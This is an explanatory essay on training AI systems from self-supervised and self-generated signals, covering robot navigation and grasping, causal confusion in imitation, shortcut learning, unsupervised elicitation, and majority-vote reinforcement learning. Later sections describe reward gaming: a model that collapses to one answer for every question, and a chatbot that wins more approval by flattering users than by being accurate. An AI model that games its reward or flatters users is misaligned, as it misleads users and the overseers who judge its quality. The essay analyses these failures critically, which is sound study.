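In 2005, the US defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless cars in the Mojave Desert. The winner, Stanford University's car, had laser scanners that measured the shape of the ground, but only close to the car. Its camera covered ground much farther away, but a colour image doesn't directly show whether a surface is flat. Dahlkamp, Kaehler and colleagues (2006), in *Self-supervised Monocular Road Detection in Desert Terrain*, describe how the laser supplied the training data for the camera:

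1. The laser finds a patch of drivable ground just ahead.
2. A program works out where that patch appears in the camera image and uses its pixels as examples of drivable ground.
3. The program looks for similar pixels farther ahead and adds that ground to the map from which the car plans its path.
4. The car moves on, the laser finds a new patch, and the loop starts again.

According to the car's logs, it could not have driven fast enough to win without the camera.

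In this loop, the link between colour and drivable ground only has to hold for the next stretch of road, because the laser soon supplies new examples. Colour does not reliably identify a road in general, so a model trained once on pale dust would probably fail on dark gravel, a typical distribution shift. The method is weakest where the ground changes abruptly. If a ditch has the same colour as the road, the camera model may mark it as drivable, and the laser can correct the mistake only once the car is close.

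In a talk on robot navigation, Hadsell calls this near-to-far learning, in which a reliable module with a limited range labels data for one with a wider range. Other vehicles have used wheel readings to label laser data as rough or smooth ground, or bumper hits to label camera images. A bumper hit is stronger evidence of an obstacle than a laser scan, which measures only shape and may not distinguish tall grass from a rock.

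### Fifty thousand grasps

The result of an action can also serve as the label. Pinto and Gupta (2015), in *Supersizing Self-supervision*, placed a two-armed robot in front of a cluttered table. The robot picked a random angle and a random point near an object, closed its gripper there and lifted. A force sensor in the gripper detected whether it was holding anything. The robot made 50,567 attempts in 700 hours. People did little more than switch it on and put objects on the table.

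Human labels would have been slower to make and also worse. People tend to mark a cup's handle as the place to grasp it, but a robot can often hold the cup elsewhere, so an unmarked spot isn't necessarily a bad one.

Only 8% of the random attempts succeeded. Pinto and Gupta used these attempts to train a network to estimate, from a small patch of the image, whether a grasp there would work at each of 18 gripper angles. Each attempt tested one angle, so training adjusted only the estimate for that angle. The robot then used the network to choose where to grasp, and 38% of the next 7,307 attempts succeeded. The failures were now more informative, because the network had rated those grasps highly. Training on about 2,000 of these attempts improved the network more than training on 20,000 random ones had.

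On a balanced test with 15 new objects, the final network predicted success or failure correctly 79.5% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the best hand-written rule. In real trials, the robot lifted new objects in 66% of attempts and familiar ones in 73%. Human labels still helped, because the network's first layers came from a model trained on ImageNet's human-labeled photos. Before the extra rounds of grasping, the network scored 76.9% with those layers and 64.6% without them.

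The sensor reading is also a proxy. It shows that the gripper has lifted something, but not that the grasp will hold. In one case, a grasp on a toy gun counted as a success, and then the gun slipped out. The reading also doesn't show whether the grasp suits a purpose, such as pouring from a cup.

### The brake light

A third signal comes from the actions people take as they work. A car can record camera images along with how the driver steers and uses the pedals. Behavioural cloning trains a policy, a model that chooses actions, to predict the driver's action from the image. Each action serves as a label for the image recorded with it, without the driver having to label anything.

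A policy trained to imitate a driver can learn to treat an effect of braking as a reason to brake. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the image includes the dashboard, the policy can learn to brake when the light is on.

| Situation | Light | Right action | Policy that uses the light |
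|---|---|---|---|
| Recording: clear road | off | drive on | drives on |
| Recording: driver braking for a pedestrian | on | brake | brakes |
| Policy in control: pedestrian steps out | off | brake | drives on |
| Policy in control: car braking, road clear again | on | release the brake | keeps braking |

In the recordings, the brake light matches the driver's braking, so training rewards the policy for using it. On the road, the light comes on only after the policy has braked, so the policy can't use it to determine when to start braking.

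A test on new recordings would hardly reveal the problem. Suppose an hour of driving, recorded at ten images a second, contains 100 three-second stretches of braking, and the light lags by one image. A policy that copies the light is wrong for one image at the start and one at the end of each stretch, or 200 of 36,000 images. It is right 99.4% of the time even though it misses the start of every stretch.

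In the language of causal inference, the driver's earlier action is a common cause of the light and of the current action. Seeing the light on is therefore different from switching it on:

$$P(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on}) \approx 1, \qquad P(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on})) = P(\text{brake})$$

The $do$ means that someone sets the light by hand. If someone turned it on this way, the driver would brake no more often than usual. Recordings contain no such interventions, and de Haan and colleagues note that data without them cannot in general show what causes what.

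### Experiments and a remedy

De Haan and colleagues tested this on two simple control tasks and three Atari games. They gave one policy the usual input and another the same input plus the previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Both learned to predict the expert's actions in new recordings almost perfectly. With enough demonstrations, the first policy came close to the expert's score, while the second needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, the second policy played worse than the first even though it predicted the expert's actions better.

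In an earlier experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, one driving policy received the car's recent path and another did not. The policy with the path predicted recorded driving better, but when driving, it covered about half the distance (145 compared with 269) and had almost twice as many collisions (6.5 compared with 3.4). A car's recent path is useful information that nobody planted as a cue, but it also reveals what the driver was just doing.

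Their remedy first trains one network to act on any subset of the input variables:

$$\pi_G(X) = f([X \odot G,\ G])$$

Here $X$ is the list of input variables and $G$ is a list of ones and zeros that keeps some of them and blanks out the rest. With 30 variables there are about a billion subsets, and the recordings can't show which is right. One way to find the right subset is to run the policy with different subsets, record the total score each time, and fit a linear model that estimates how much each variable helps. The other is to collect the situations in which the policy's actions differ most between subsets and ask an expert what to do in them.

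Running the policies recovered most of the lost performance on the two control tasks within tens of attempts. In Pong, the method correctly kept the ball and paddles and discarded the number. Asking the expert worked on the control tasks and took far fewer questions than DAgger, the standard method of this kind, but it failed on the Atari games. The remedy needs input that separates the causes from the irrelevant cues. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the variables together in one task, the results got worse. They had not yet tried the remedy on realistic driving.

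Later methods avoid the extra interaction by using other knowledge. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses only recordings but assumes that the misleading cue is the previous action. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state instead of asking an expert, and *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people looked. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a family of such failures, including driving policies that learn from the speedometer that a stopped car stays stopped. It concludes that nobody has shown that a fix for one of these failures works for another, except for the laborious fix of repeatedly asking an expert.

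### Camera angles in general-purpose policies

Most general-purpose robot policies also learn from demonstrations. Vision-language-action models take in camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the spoon on the towel", and output movements. Developers usually start from a model already trained on images and text, hoping that what it learned about both will carry over.

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave that instruction to three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings. All three tried to pick up a Coke can instead, a task from a different part of the collection. Xing and colleagues attribute this to how the collection was assembled. Many laboratories contributed, each with its own robot, room, camera positions and short list of tasks, so a policy can infer the task from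 the background.

They describe this mathematically for two equally large datasets that have no tasks or camera angles in common. If $u$ is the task and $v$ the camera angle, the strength of the link between them is

$$\frac{2I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $I$ is mutual information, $H$ is uncertainty in bits, and $C$ adds up the uncertainty about task and angle within each dataset. With one task and one angle per dataset, $C$ is 0 and the link is 1, the maximum. With four equally common tasks and four angles in each, $C$ is 8 and the link falls to 1/3. The angle still reveals which dataset a recording came from, though, and so rules out half the tasks. Removing the link completely requires overlap between the datasets.

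An experiment with a real robot arm supports this. Xing and colleagues trained π0, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, on one object filmed from one angle and another object from a second angle. When they swapped the angles, the policy succeeded 20% of the time and often went for the wrong object. After they added recordings of a third object from both angles, it succeeded 75% of the time and no longer went for the wrong object. More variety can also hurt performance. In a simulation, going from two camera angles to ten, with a different angle for each task, reduced another policy's success on new combinations to zero.

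Shortcuts depend on the model as well as the data. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several policies on the same two simulated tasks, each with its own camera angle. When the angles were swapped, π0 attempted the wrong task 99% of the time. The much smaller SmolVLA never did, but it completed the right task only 10% of the time. Their remedy trains the image features so that a classifier can't easily identify the task from them. This raised π0's success rate from 0% to 48%, but it worked in only two of three runs for the newer π0.5, and no experiment used more than two tasks at a time.

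### Policies that ignore the instruction

*APT* (2026) shows why a policy may learn to ignore its instructions. If the image leaves at most $\epsilon$ of uncertainty about the instruction, then

$$L_{\text{image}} \leq L_{\text{image + instruction}} + \epsilon$$

where each $L$ is the lowest loss that a policy with that input can reach. When every scene in the training data has only one task, $\epsilon$ is 0 and reading the instruction doesn't reduce the loss at all.

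In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They first removed the instructions, then asked the robot to do something new in a familiar scene. The table gives the success rates.

| Policy | With instruction | Without | Without, all tasks in one scene | New request: does it | New request: does the old task |
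|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

When all the tasks share one scene, the image doesn't show which one to do, and the policies mostly fail without an instruction. This means they can use language when they have to. Fang and colleagues therefore compute the action with and without the instruction and exaggerate the difference. This raised π0.5's success rate on new requests from 13.2% to 21.7%, which is still low.

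High scores on LIBERO are weak evidence that a model understands language. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that receives a task number instead of an instruction. It scored 92 to 100% on LIBERO's four parts, within one point of the best published result on three of them. On RoboCasa, a set of kitchen tasks with more varied scenes, it scored 18.8%, compared with 79.2% for the best policy. In March 2026 alone, 79 papers reported results on LIBERO.

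### Policies that ignore what the camera shows

These policies need their cameras. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced all the images with black ones, and success rates fell almost to zero. But a policy can use the image to recognise a familiar scene and then reach to where the object was in training. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) moved the objects, and policies that had succeeded more than 90% of the time nearly always failed.

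Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, recorded where six robot policies closed the gripper after the requested object had swapped places with another. Five almost always went to the old place. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, although its internal attention to the object's name had shifted to the new place. The instruction can influence π0.5's movements directly, or through the image by picking out the named object. By a strict count, π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. With the objects in their usual places, π0.5 succeeded in 199 of 200 attempts without the direct route. It had learned to find the object, but a memorised link between words and places usually overrode this. Strengthening the image route and weakening the direct one, without retraining, raised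 task success from 16.6% to 40.8%.

The failure can be avoided. *RageVLA* (2026), a policy trained with augmentations, succeeded in 96.5% of attempts on LIBERO's object tasks with the objects' positions swapped.

A robot's policy can also avoid relying on the camera by using readings of the robot's own joint positions. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) reports that policies with these readings memorise the paths in their training data. When policies did not have the readings and used two wide-angle cameras on the wrists, success rose from 0% to 85% at new heights and from 6% to 64% at new horizontal positions.

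Joint readings can act as a shortcut when objects move, but removing them can also take away a useful backup when a camera fails. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) had a real robot put a block in a bowl. When the camera that shows the whole scene was blacked out, π0.5 succeeded in 9 of 10 trials with joint readings and in none without them. When the wrist camera was blacked out, it always failed.

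### Tests against the world and against a recording

The desert car's laser and the grasping robot's force sensor both measure the physical world. When the car reaches ground that the camera model has marked as drivable, the laser scans it. When the robot tries a grasp, the object either rises or stays on the table, and the force reading is trustworthy as long as the robot can't change it without lifting the object. Choosing grasps at random also helped, because it was an intervention, like switching on the brake light by hand, and kept human habits such as reaching for handles out of the data. All the attempts used the same kind of white tabletop and the same kind of gripper, so the results are only weak evidence about other conditions.

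Behavioural cloning compares the policy's action only with the recorded one. Braking slightly too late adds only a few errors among thousands of images, and the loss doesn't depend on whether the car hits anyone. LIBERO simulates the physical result, but when the objects are always in the same places, a policy can pass by memorising them. Testing the physical result exposes a shortcut only if the test changes the conditions that made the shortcut work.

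Such tests are also slow and sometimes dangerous. A robot can learn to grasp by dropping thousands of objects, but a car that learned to brake by trial and error would hit pedestrians. De Haan and colleagues say their own remedy has a similar problem, because it may be impossible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations where advice would most help a half-trained policy.

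## A language model's agreement with itself

A robot can test its grasp by lifting the object. Many questions people ask language models have no such test, and the people asking may be unable to check the answers. Researchers have therefore tried using the consistency of a model's own answers as the training signal.

A camera and a microphone record the same event separately, so an error in one often leaves the other unaffected. When both views come from one language model, their errors are not independent, although co-training assumes they are. A model that has picked up the myth that the colour red makes bulls angry will probably repeat it however the question is worded, so its answers will agree and be wrong.

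The idea is still plausible, because a model may have learned more than its answers show. Language models first learn to predict text, and a good one will reproduce common mistakes where people tend to make them. But knowing what is true also helps it predict text. These methods try to bring out what the model has already learned.

### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for this knowledge in a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns every yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Without changing the model, CCS runs it on both statements and uses a probe, a small classifier, to estimate from the activations the probability that each is true.

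The most obvious difference between the two statements is the last word. To hide it, CCS subtracts the average activation of all the "yes" statements from each "yes" statement, and does the same for "no". It then trains the probe to minimise this loss, averaged over all the questions:

$$L = \left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\ p(x^-)\}^2$$

Here $p(x^+)$ and $p(x^-)$ are the probabilities that the "yes" and "no" statements are true. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by always answering 0.5. The second term prevents that, because it is small only when one of the two probabilities is close to 0. On its own, the second term could also be minimized in a useless way, by giving both statements a probability of 0.

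Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS answered 71.2% correctly. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after a correction for their tendency to favour one answer. A classifier trained with labels on the same activations reached 83.7%. The loss does not determine which of the probe's two answers means "yes", so Burns and colleagues reported the accuracy of whichever reading scored higher. This choice uses only one bit of information from the labels, but it means even a useless probe scores at least 50%.

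They also tried to mislead the models by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when it was asked directly. The accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. For that model at least, the activations remained a good guide to the truth even though its answers had become less accurate.

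### Any yes-or-no feature will do

It is easy to construct a feature of a text, other than its truth, that satisfies both terms of the CCS loss, though the argument for CCS was that few such features exist. For example, a probe could track whether the question mentions an animal, favouring "yes" if it does and "no" if it doesn't.

| Question | Truth probe, "yes" and "no" | Loss | Animal probe, "yes" and "no" | Loss |
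|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do cows lay eggs? | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Is 7 a prime number? | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.0025 |

In every case the two probabilities add to 1, so the first term is zero. The smaller probability is 0.05, so the second term is 0.05², or 0.0025. The animal probe gets both questions wrong but has the same loss as the truth probe.

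Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that, for any yes-or-no feature of the questions, some probe tracks that feature and achieves the lowest possible loss. The proof shows only that such probes exist. A simple probe may be unable to compute a given feature from the activations, and training may not find a probe that can. The feature a trained probe tracks depends on what is most prominent in the activations, and that could still be the truth.

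They tested this with film reviews, which the probe had to classify as positive or negative. They ended a random half of the prompts with the word "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". With the language model Chinchilla-70B, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the CCS probes instead distinguished the two words perfectly. The probes differed only in their random starting weights, and those that didn't distinguish the words didn't detect the sentiment either.

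Real data rarely contain anything like this, so the next experiment added the opinion of a character called Alice, again at random. The probes predicted her opinion well but the actual sentiment badly. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only detect whether the last word, "positive" or "negative", matches the one attributed to Alice, rather than represent anyone's opinion. With a model trained to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when the prompt stated Alice's opinion several times.

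In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice's answers to questions about the topics of other texts, but not her opinion about the text in question. She disliked capitalism, so she answered incorrectly when the topic was a company and correctly otherwise. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer for companies, as Alice would have, but did well on other topics. Other unsupervised methods mostly still gave the right answer.

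In the experiments with inserted words and opinions, a classifier trained with labels could still find the right answer in the activations. The consistency loss may not have contributed much even when CCS worked. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS made similar predictions to principal component analysis, which only finds the direction in which the activations of the two statements differ most. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) offers an explanation, in which subtracting the averages removes the most salient difference, the last word, and the probe then finds the next most salient one. The inserted words are a shortcut, like the numbers that Bleeker and colleagues planted in images and captions.

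Burns argued in 2022 that a model probably has only a few truth-like features, so people could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because representing what many different people believe helps a model predict web text. The beliefs of a political party or a superstitious person can be as consistent as the truth, so more consistency requirements would not necessarily exclude them.

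### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a richer form of consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), looks for a set of labels that fit together when the model considers them all at once. The model has had no training beyond predicting text. For a set $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

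$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_{i} \ln P(y_i \mid x_i,\ D \setminus (x_i, y_i)) - I(D)$$

The sum measures mutual predictability, which is how much probability the model assigns to each example's label when given all the other examples with their labels. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both marked as correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

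Suppose there are two pairs of opposing claims about which behaviour is more harmless. One pair compares lying with honesty, and the other compares cheating on a software test with writing correct code. Exactly one claim in each pair must be true, which leaves four possible labellings. Labelling honesty and correct code as more harmless scores well because someone who sees one of these judgements can guess the other. A mixed labelling that favours honesty and cheating is just as logical but harder to predict.

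There are far too many labellings to try them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to about eight examples.
2. It picks another example and asks the model for the most likely label, given the labels so far.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, it tries the consistent combinations and keeps the one with the highest score.
4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it may still accept the change, with a probability that shrinks with the size of the fall and as the search goes on.

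The search can return to earlier examples and correct their labels. When Wen and colleagues started it with eight wrong labels, accuracy dropped only moderately. Without the check for contradictions, the search sometimes gave every example the same label, which made the labels perfectly predictable but useless. This happened almost every time on one of the tasks.

Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the labels. The table compares the results with those from training on the benchmarks' own labels and on labels from GPT-4o, a commercial model.

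| Task | Benchmark's labels | ICM's labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Is this claim true or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |

In the last row, each training label came from one person, while each test label was the majority view of four people. ICM's labels therefore beat the noisy judgements of individuals at predicting what a group would say. In the blog task, people were right only 60% of the time, so training on their labels would have limited the model's accuracy.

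In the most ambitious test, on Claude 4 Sonnet, Wen and colleagues used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies. They used these labels to train a reward model, which scores replies during reinforcement learning. The resulting assistant did as well on average as one trained with a reward model based on Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. Another Anthropic reward model produced these scores, so the result shows agreement with the company's existing standard and doesn't establish whether the assistant was better for its users.

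### What ICM cannot find

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that they expected ICM to fail. They imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and had ICM label which of two poems that person would call better. ICM did no better than guessing. Labels based on the sun would have been perfectly coherent, but the search had no way to find them, because how the model rates poems has little to do with the sun. The score rewards coherence, as the CCS loss does, but which coherent concept the search finds depends on what is salient to the model.

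Another of their tests supports the same conclusion. Labels that were exactly as accurate as ICM's but had randomly scattered errors worked less well. ICM's errors seem to follow the model's own understanding of the task. This makes the labels easier to learn from, but it also means the errors don't average out in co-training as random noise does.

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* found that, on ICM's own datasets, showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53 to 93% of the gap between giving it no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones. Random labels contain no information about the right answers, so they probably help by showing the model what kind of question and answer to expect, which a model trained only to predict text may not work out from a bare question. Much of ICM's improvement over the bare question may have the same cause,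 which leaves open how much its search adds.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), by contrast, gives a theoretical argument that coherence should help. With few labels, a large model can fit many different rules. A standard way to choose between them is to prefer the simplest, and the theory measures simplicity by the probability the pretrained model assigns to a whole set of behaviours. That model has learned from the largest sample of text available, so it is the best practical guide to which rules are plausible. In this account, the method is only semi-supervised, since it relies on all the human writing in the original training data. The guarantee therefore holds only to the extent that what the text makes plausible is also true.

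In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual benchmarks are too favourable. They built harder tests for CCS, for a method related to ICM that uses less compute and repeatedly relabels its own examples, and for several other methods. Some of these methods learn from labels on an easy task, such as which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that the learning carries over to hard tasks.

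In one test, the methods had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions reduced most methods' accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two, presumably because these features are less salient to the model. In another test, the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct. Almost every method's labels matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts.

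The second challenge was unbalanced data. Someone looking for malicious computer commands will usually have mostly harmless examples. When at least 99% of the training examples were harmless, no method that learned from them reached an AUC above 75%. A probe trained on the easy labelled task reached 87% with the larger of two models, but 67% with the smaller one. On the maths problems, however, CCS did as well as usual or better when every training solution was wrong.

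The third problem was questions without a definite answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths questions with political opinions, and the methods assigned about as much confidence to the opinions as to the maths. Combining several probes, or adding labels from the easy task, helped in some tests but did not reliably solve any of the three problems.

They did not test ICM itself or train any models on the labels, and some of the mixtures were artificial. Still, their warning about silent failure applies to ICM too. These methods are most useful where nobody has the right answers, and without those answers we can't measure whether a method has found the truth or something else that is consistent.

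### Majority votes as rewards

Mathematical problems often have a single short answer, which makes agreement easy to measure. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, have a model answer each question 64 times and treat the most common answer as correct. The reward for an answer $\hat{y}_i$ is

$$R(\hat{y}_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y}_i \text{ is the most common answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

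Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains a model on the test questions themselves, without showing it the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in maths, improved its score from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for American high-school students, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the MATH-500 problem set. Its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

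The model did clearly better than its original majority votes on every benchmark tested. As it improved, its votes improved too, which gave it better labels for the next round.

That depends on the vote being right often enough. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 15, and a model answers it 100 times, giving 12 in 55 attempts, 15 in 35, and something else in 10. Because 12 wins the vote, every 12 gets a reward of 1 and every other answer gets 0. The average reward is 0.55, and training makes answers that score above the average more likely and answers that score below it less likely. If each round doubles the odds of the rewarded answer, the shares change as follows.

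| Round | Wrong answer, 12 | Right answer, 15 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 55% | 35% | 0.55 |
| 1 | 71% | 23% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 83% | 13% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 91% | 7% | 0.91 |

The reward rises steadily while the model gets worse. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because the wrong answer wins the first vote about 80% of the time with 16 samples and about 96% with 64.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two sources of error. One is chance error from a limited sample, which a method can detect and allow for. The other is bias in the model, where its most common answer is wrong, and a method generally can't identify this without outside information. The paper's method therefore addresses only the sampling error. It matched or beat the best earlier method in 24 of 30 comparisons.

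Zuo and colleagues argue that a wrong majority vote often does little harm. At the start of training on the AIME questions, the majority answer was right only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most common answer made up only 16.6% of all answers. Most of the other answers were also wrong, so the reward of 0 they received was correct.

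This defence is weaker than it sounds. If 16 of 100 answers agree on a wrong number, 5 are right and 79 are wrong in other ways, then 79% of the rewards are correct, but training reinforces only the wrong answer that the 16 share. The defence also doesn't cover the 55% case, where only 10 of the 100 rewards are correct. When errors are shared instead of scattered, it suggests that the model has a misconception and isn't just guessing, and majority voting doesn't protect against misconceptions.

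Two other methods try to make the votes more reliable. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as correct only when the agreement is strong, and also uses votes to mark some answers as wrong. This helps when the vote is close, but even a strict threshold would accept a wrong answer that nearly all the samples share. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to check answers, so a wrong answer can lose the vote even if it is the most common one. This is a stronger remedy because the tool's errors need not match the model's, but it only works for questions that a tool can check.

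### Collapse to a single answer

Even if most votes are right at first, a model can increase the reward by giving the same answer to every question, without solving any of them. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues observed this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority votes on three collections of problems and tested it on others. On two of the collections, it did about as well as the same model trained with the correct answers, and at its best it roughly doubled its initial accuracy.

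On the third and hardest collection, with about 17,000 problems, accuracy rose as usual for the first 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped almost to its maximum. The model was now producing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. This is the solution that Becker and Hinton ruled out in 1992 by requiring their modules' outputs to vary as well as agree. Majority voting compares only answers to the same question, so it does not require answers to vary between questions.

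Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to prevent or delay the collapse. One is to stop training in time, which requires a small set of problems with known answers (they used 1% of the collection). Another is to collect all the votes before training starts, so that the model can't change the labels by becoming more uniform. This worked about as well as constantly updating the votes. They also tried training only on the easiest third of the problems. Choosing the problems on which the original model's answers agreed most worked well and required no known answers, but it leaves out the hard problems, for which correct answers are likely to be scarcest.

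Training on a small test set is safer. With only 30 problems, the model soon gave one fixed answer to each. The reward was then constant, so further training had almost no effect and accuracy remained high.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include some of the researchers behind *TTRL*, later compared many rewards of this kind. Some measure agreement between answers, and others measure the model's confidence in a single answer. In theory, they all make the model more likely to do what it already tended to do. This improves accuracy when the answers the model is confident in tend to be correct, and lowers accuracy when they don't. In the experiments, every method first improved performance and then hurt it. The timing of the collapse depended mainly on the model and much less on the details of the method.

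They still recommend these rewards for small sets of test questions, where they found no collapse even when all the initial majority answers were wrong. For larger training runs, they suggest rewards that don't depend on the model's current answers. One option is to use tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, which gave steady improvement without a collapse in early results. Another is to have the model reason about what comes next in an existing text and reward it for predicting correctly. This reward again comes from a natural signal, and the model can't earn it just by agreeing with itself, because someone else wrote the text.

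### Gains from random rewards

A model's improvement after training on majority votes doesn't show that the votes were informative. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards and measuring the change on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
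| A majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The coin toss contains no information about the problem, but it produced a gain almost four-fifths as large as the one from majority votes. So on this model and test, fewer than six of the 27.1 points gained from majority votes are evidence that agreement is a good guide to correctness.

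Results differed in the other model families tested. For OLMo2-7B, only rewards based on correct answers brought a significant gain. Random rewards left most models outside the Qwen family unchanged or made them worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gains from weaker rewards almost disappeared on the 2025 AIME, whose questions were newer than the model. Those rewards changed its score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and rewards based on correct answers did clearly better.

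Shao and colleagues noticed that the model often wrote code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, even when the reward was meaningless. A later version of *Spurious Rewards* traces this increase to the training algorithm, which limits how far one update can change the model. As a side effect, this limit can strengthen whatever the model already does often, even when the rewards are random. For this model, that included writing code, which happened to help.

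Others suspect that the model had seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the debate and reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a benchmark without leaked problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that meaningless rewards lead Qwen models to retrieve memorised answers. But a third group found that random rewards also improved models outside the Qwen family, and considered the side effect of the algorithm too small to explain the gains. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that the question is open.

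*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the input also matters. It trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random text, with or without an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Outcomes with and without the instruction differed sharply, although neither the rewards nor the random text contained any mathematics. The instruction alone can prompt useful behaviour, which random updates can then reinforce.

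Majority votes may still be informative despite these results. Zuo and colleagues reported gains outside the Qwen family, such as a rise from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500 for a Llama model. Shao and colleagues ran the same method on ten models and found that it consistently helped Qwen models but often brought no gain for the others. Measuring how much a given model learns from the votes would still require comparing it, preferably on questions written after its original training, with the same model trained on random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu suggest a comparison that requires less compute, in which a model trained to reason better should at least outperform the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt.

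## User reactions and sensor readings that a model can influence

CLIP learns from captions that people wrote before training, so a caption about a polar bear remains evidence of what is in the photograph, whatever the model learns. A chatbot that learns from its users' reactions can influence them, because users react to what it has just written. Training can raise its score by making the replies better, or by making users react more favourably to replies that are no better. Majority-vote rewards also shift as the model changes, but the model can raise them just by agreeing with itself, without affecting a person or a sensor.

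### Approval without quality

Suppose a chatbot answers 70% of questions correctly. Users can't always tell whether an answer is correct, and they give a thumbs-up to 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. If the chatbot starts each answer by praising the question, these thumbs-up rates rise to 90% and 70%. The table compares adding praise with making the chatbot more accurate.

| Chatbot | Correct answers | Answers with a thumbs-up |
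|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 68% |
| More accurate | 90% | 76% |
| Flattering | 70% | 84% |

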